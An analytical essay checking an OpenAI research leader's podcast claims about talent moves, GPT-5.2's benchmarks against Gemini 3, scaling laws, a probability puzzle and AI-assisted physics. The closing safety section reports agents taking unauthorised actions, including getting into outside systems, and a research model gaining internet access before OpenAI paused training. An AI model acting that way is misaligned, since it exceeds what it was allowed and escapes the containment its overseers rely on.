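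Others moved from Meta to OpenAI. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each spent less than a month at Meta's new lab before returning to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), which drew on WIRED's reporting. But BrainAI Pro's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) cites The Verge as reporting that Verma never started the job. Meta had hired Knight from Elon Musk's xAI, not from OpenAI. Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, also went to OpenAI. Meta paused most hiring for the lab that same month.

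These moves all happened before Chen spoke to Vance, and they support his complaint about the "unidirectional flow". The Information's *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* calls the number of former Meta staff at OpenAI "massive", but a company with thousands of employees hires many people from Meta who have never trained a model.

The pattern continued in 2026, when Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, a prominent Google researcher, joined OpenAI in July, and Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly about to return there. These moves suggest that OpenAI could still attract well-known people a year after Meta's campaign, which probably supports Chen better than his remarks about soup. But his picture of a company defending itself against recruiters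 looks incomplete, because OpenAI also recruits from other companies. More than 400 former Apple employees now work there, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

Because Chen focused on Meta, he also didn't address people who might leave OpenAI for other reasons, as Jerry Tworek did five weeks after the episode. Almost anyone would count Tworek among OpenAI's key people.

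## His claims about models, AGI and safety, compared with later events

Researchers choosing an employer also cared about which company had the best models, and Gemini 3 had just set record scores on many benchmarks. Vance asked what happens inside OpenAI when a rival does that. Chen called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said OpenAI had internal models "that perform at the level of Gemini 3", would release them soon, and could follow them with better ones.

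### Models as good as Gemini 3

Altman sounded less comfortable in a memo to staff, warning that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by The Information. On 1 December, the day the episode came out, he declared a "code red" and, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, told employees to delay putting advertisements in ChatGPT and improve the models instead. In the episode, Chen had advised listeners not to get caught up in competition. He and Altman may have disagreed less than this suggests, because Altman also wrote in his memo that it was "critically important" for most researchers to stay focused on superintelligence.

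Chen was making a similar claim in private. The Information reported that in the last week of November he told some colleagues that a new model, codenamed Garlic, was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in OpenAI's own tests of coding and reasoning. On 1 December, Altman told colleagues that another model, which OpenAI was about to launch, was "ahead" of Gemini 3 in internal tests. So Chen probably didn't make up the claim for the podcast, though he also had reasons to reassure his colleagues.

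OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about three weeks after the conversation, so Chen's "soon" was accurate. Most of the work must have been done before he spoke, because such a model takes longer than three weeks to build. R&D World says GPT-5.2 is Garlic, but The Information had treated Garlic as a separate and possibly bigger release, so it is unclear which model Chen meant.

The table compares GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro. The companies themselves reported all the scores except the last. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* and R&D World collected them. The last row is an average of ten benchmarks by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

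| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 52.9% | 31.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (understanding software screens) | 86.3% | 72.7% |
| Video-MMMU (knowledge from videos) | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| MMMLU (multilingual questions) | 89.6% | 91.8% |
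| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 34.5% | 37.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 73 | 73 |

Chen's claim of "at the level of" holds up well, since the independent average is a tie. Altman's "ahead" is harder to defend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in a round-up, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, that some independent tests favoured Google. On one test, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong guesses equally, Gemini 3 scored +13% and GPT-5.2 scored −4%.

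OpenAI ran most of its tests at the highest reasoning setting, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and many customers would use a cheaper one. Chen himself gave Latent Space a more general reason for caution about benchmark scores in June 2026. Developers can "benchmax" by training heavily on problems very similar to those in a benchmark, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. He said the field was in an "evals crisis" because models had saturated the best-known tests, and he wanted the people who write tests to work separately from those who improve the models.

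OpenAI still faced commercial competition from Google after matching Gemini 3. Later in December, Altman said Google's model had not yet had the impact OpenAI feared, but had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* reported that ChatGPT's share of the AI app market had fallen from 87% to 71% in a year, while Google's had grown from about 5% to more than 15%.

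### Pre-training and scaling

Chen attributed OpenAI's position to half a year of "supercharging our pre-training efforts". He said he and Pachocki had built a strong team for this work, and he thought OpenAI could now compete with Gemini 3 "easily on pre-training".

Chen did not tell Vance why OpenAI had needed the half-year push, but The Decoder's account of the memo suggests a reason. OpenAI had reportedly struggled with pre-training, and some optimisations stopped working as researchers scaled up GPT-5 during its development. Altman acknowledged Google's "excellent work", especially in pre-training, and OpenAI was preparing a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix bugs in its own process. The push was therefore at least partly an attempt to catch up, although Chen had said OpenAI was not in the business of catching up.

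Some evidence suggests that the push produced results. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that the new model's knowledge ran to the end of August 2025, while that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 stopped at September 2024. OpenAI must have trained the new model on more recent data, although it could have done so by training an older model further. The company said it had made improvements "including in pretraining" but did not disclose the model's size, design or training data.

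The word "easily" is much harder to support. Benchmarks measure a finished model, after post-training and with reasoning switched on, so outsiders can't isolate the contribution of pre-training. Tests that depend most on stored knowledge probably come closest to measuring it. On MMMLU, one such test, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.1 points more than GPT-5.1 and stayed behind Gemini 3 Pro, while its ARC-AGI-2 score tripled. That pattern looks more like a gain in reasoning, though MMMLU scores were already so high that there was little room to improve.

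In June 2026 Chen defended pre-training more broadly. He said that scaling laws had held for "almost 10 orders of magnitude", a factor of nearly ten billion, and that he saw no reason for them to stop. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to past training runs. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the model's average prediction error (the logarithm of its perplexity), C is the compute used in training, and E is the error that no amount of compute can remove. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If α were 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable error by about 11%. Ten such increases would leave roughly a third of it. The returns are steady, but each one costs ten times as much as the last.

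Chen argues that people have announced the end of pre-training many times, and each time better engineering or a new research idea has overcome the obstacle. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5 may be a recent example. But this means the scaling law has held partly because researchers kept fixing problems, and their past success doesn't guarantee that they will fix the next one. It also doesn't predict whether a company can find the data and money for another tenfold increase.

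### Programming contests

While OpenAI was developing its reasoning models, staff also measured progress by comparing the models' results in programming contests with their own. The early models performed like an average contestant. Chen was later shocked to see in a meeting that they had passed him. Pachocki was "still a bit smug", but a model overtook him within a month or two.

Chen then said a model had come second that summer in a contest against the world's top "optimization" programmers. The transcript gives the site as Codeforces, a popular contest site, but in the a16z interview two months earlier it was AtCoder, a Japanese site, which is almost certainly right. AtCoder runs optimisation contests, in which contestants compete to find the best approximate answer to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. Chen also said the models had gone from hundredth place to the top five in a year.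 He didn't say which ranking he meant, and a high place in one event is weaker evidence than a ranking built up over many.

Chen described a problem from the International Olympiad in Informatics that was "very ad hoc", meaning that no standard technique applies, and that he did not expect the models to solve. It turned out to be one of the easier problems for them, although a program that only matched new problems to old ones should have had difficulty with it. Chen concluded that people and models have different intuitions about what is difficult, and would therefore work well together in research.

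### The puzzle about 42

Chen had one mathematics puzzle that no model he had tried could quite solve. The task is to pick a whole number from 0 to 41 with equal probability. The solver may only use generators that pick at random from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number below 42, and must call them as few times as possible on average.

Since 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, the obvious method takes three calls, one each to the generators for 2, 3 and 7, and combines the results. A better method calls the generator for 41 twice, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs. Each of the 42 numbers gets 40 pairs, which accounts for 1,680, and the solver starts again if the leftover pair comes up. This takes an average of 2 × 1,681/1,680, or about 2.001, calls.

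Chen did not give the best answer, but it is exactly two calls, and it relies on the fact that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 = 41/42:

1. Call the generator for 41.
2. For 21 of its 41 possible results, call the generator for 2 next. For another 14, call the generator for 3. For the remaining 6, call the generator for 7.
3. This produces 42 final outcomes from each of the three second generators (21 × 2, 14 × 3 and 6 × 7). Assign one of each kind to every number from 0 to 41.

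Each number then has probability 1/41 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7) = 1/42. No method can use fewer calls, because each result of one call has a probability of at least 1/41, which is more than the 1/42 each number should have.

Chen said the models got "pretty close to the optimal solution", and an answer like the 2.001 method would fit that description. His remark applies only to models he had tried by November 2025. He hesitated to describe the puzzle in case developers trained on it. If a later model solved it, the result would be hard to interpret because the model might have been trained on the puzzle.

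### The physicist and GPT-5 Pro

Chen described a physicist friend who thought the models were "cute but not super useful". Three days after the launch of GPT-5 Pro, Chen challenged him to try something ambitious. The friend gave the model his latest paper, and it "thought for 30 minutes and just got it". Chen compared the friend's reaction to Lee Sedol's when AlphaGo played move 37.

The friend was Alex Lupsasca, a black hole specialist at Vanderbilt University. Chen left out part of the story. According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the model failed at first and succeeded only after Chen got Lupsasca to give it an easier textbook problem as a warm-up.

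Lupsasca had asked for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole that do not change with time:

∂/∂r [(r² − 2Mr + a²) ∂ψ/∂r] + ∂/∂x [(1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x] = 0

Here ψ is the wave, r is the distance from the black hole, x is the cosine of the angle from its axis, M is its mass and a measures its spin. A symmetry is a transformation that turns any solution of the equation into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found an unexpected set of symmetries that help explain why tides do not deform black holes.

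GPT-5 Pro worked for about five minutes and wrongly answered that there were no symmetries beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then gave it a warm-up, the same problem without the black hole (M and a set to zero), which it solved in about ten minutes. When he repeated his original question in the same conversation, it found the right answer in about 18 minutes.

The warm-up and the second attempt together took almost half an hour, so Chen's figure is fair. But it isn't fair to say the model "just got it", because that leaves out the hint, which Chen himself had suggested. OpenAI Academy also makes the result sound easier than it was by describing the guidance as "minimal". The hint matters because Lupsasca already knew the answer, and a researcher who didn't could have accepted the first reply and given up on a good idea.

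Chen undersold the model in another respect. Lupsasca gave it only the equation, not his paper. The paper came out in June 2025, months after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the result from it.

The experience persuaded Lupsasca to approach OpenAI, which hired him in October, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). When Chen told Vance about his friend, Lupsasca was therefore already working for Chen or one of his colleagues. Listeners might have wanted to know this, although it doesn't change the mathematics.

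Chen predicted that such moments would "keep happening more and more", and a stronger example came from the same physicist in early 2026. Lupsasca's former doctoral supervisor, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, was working with two colleagues on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had often assumed that one kind of gluon amplitude (a quantity used to calculate the probability of an interaction) was always zero. The group suspected that it could be nonzero in a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time, but they had tried for about a year to simplify their formula, a sum of 32 complicated terms, without success.

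GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the result by hand and writing it up. Nobody knew the answer in advance this time, so this result is much better evidence than the black hole story. When the physicists asked the model to do the same research on gravitons, the proposed particles of gravity, it produced 110 pages in about a day, which took three weeks to check.

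Benchmarks would not have predicted this. Mowshowitz's round-up lists GPT-5.2 at 0% on a physics reasoning test, against 9% for Gemini 3. Expert users chose the gluon problem and had already done much of the preparation, which a fixed test doesn't allow for. By June 2026 Chen thought people almost took it for granted that models could solve very difficult research problems.

### Automated research and AGI

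A model that can do physics research may also be able to do AI research, which OpenAI has made an explicit goal. In a November 2025 memo, Altman wrote of "very ambitious bets", which probably included automating AI research. In June 2026 Chen called "self-sustained research" by models one of his organisation's big goals. Asked whether AGI would need two or three more breakthroughs, he declined to give a number but said there were "many shots on goal" and that he was "pretty sure it'll work". That prediction can't be tested because it includes no date or definition of AGI.

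OpenAI's own targets are more specific. In September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an automated research intern, its name for AI that carries out research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The freely available part of Chen's conversation with Vance contains no timetable, so OpenAI's dates can't be used to test what he said there.

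In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

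Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate the gain if researchers assigned harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks where agents fail. An agent that finishes nearly half of these short assignments could reasonably be called an intern, but it is still some way from being able to choose a research question and pursue it for months.

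### Safety

In the freely available part of the interview, Chen mentioned safety only once, when he described OpenAI's founding spirit as advancing AGI research "at all costs" and added, "do it in a safe way, of course". He and Vance discussed alignment later, in the hour that the free transcript leaves out, so his views at the time can't be compared with anything he said after the events of 2026.

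OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on protecting vulnerable users. On OpenAI's own scale from 0 to 1, the Thinking version's score for handling conversations about mental health rose from 0.684 to 0.915. Its score for emotional reliance on the model also improved, but that score got very slightly worse in the faster Instant version.

The problems of 2026 were different because agents were taking actions nobody had authorised, including getting into outside computer systems. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a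 job's output within 35 seconds.

An 11-day pause sets back a company in a close race, so OpenAI does not pursue research literally "at all costs". But it paused only after its containment had failed. Chen shares responsibility for that, since his research organisation's work includes alignment.
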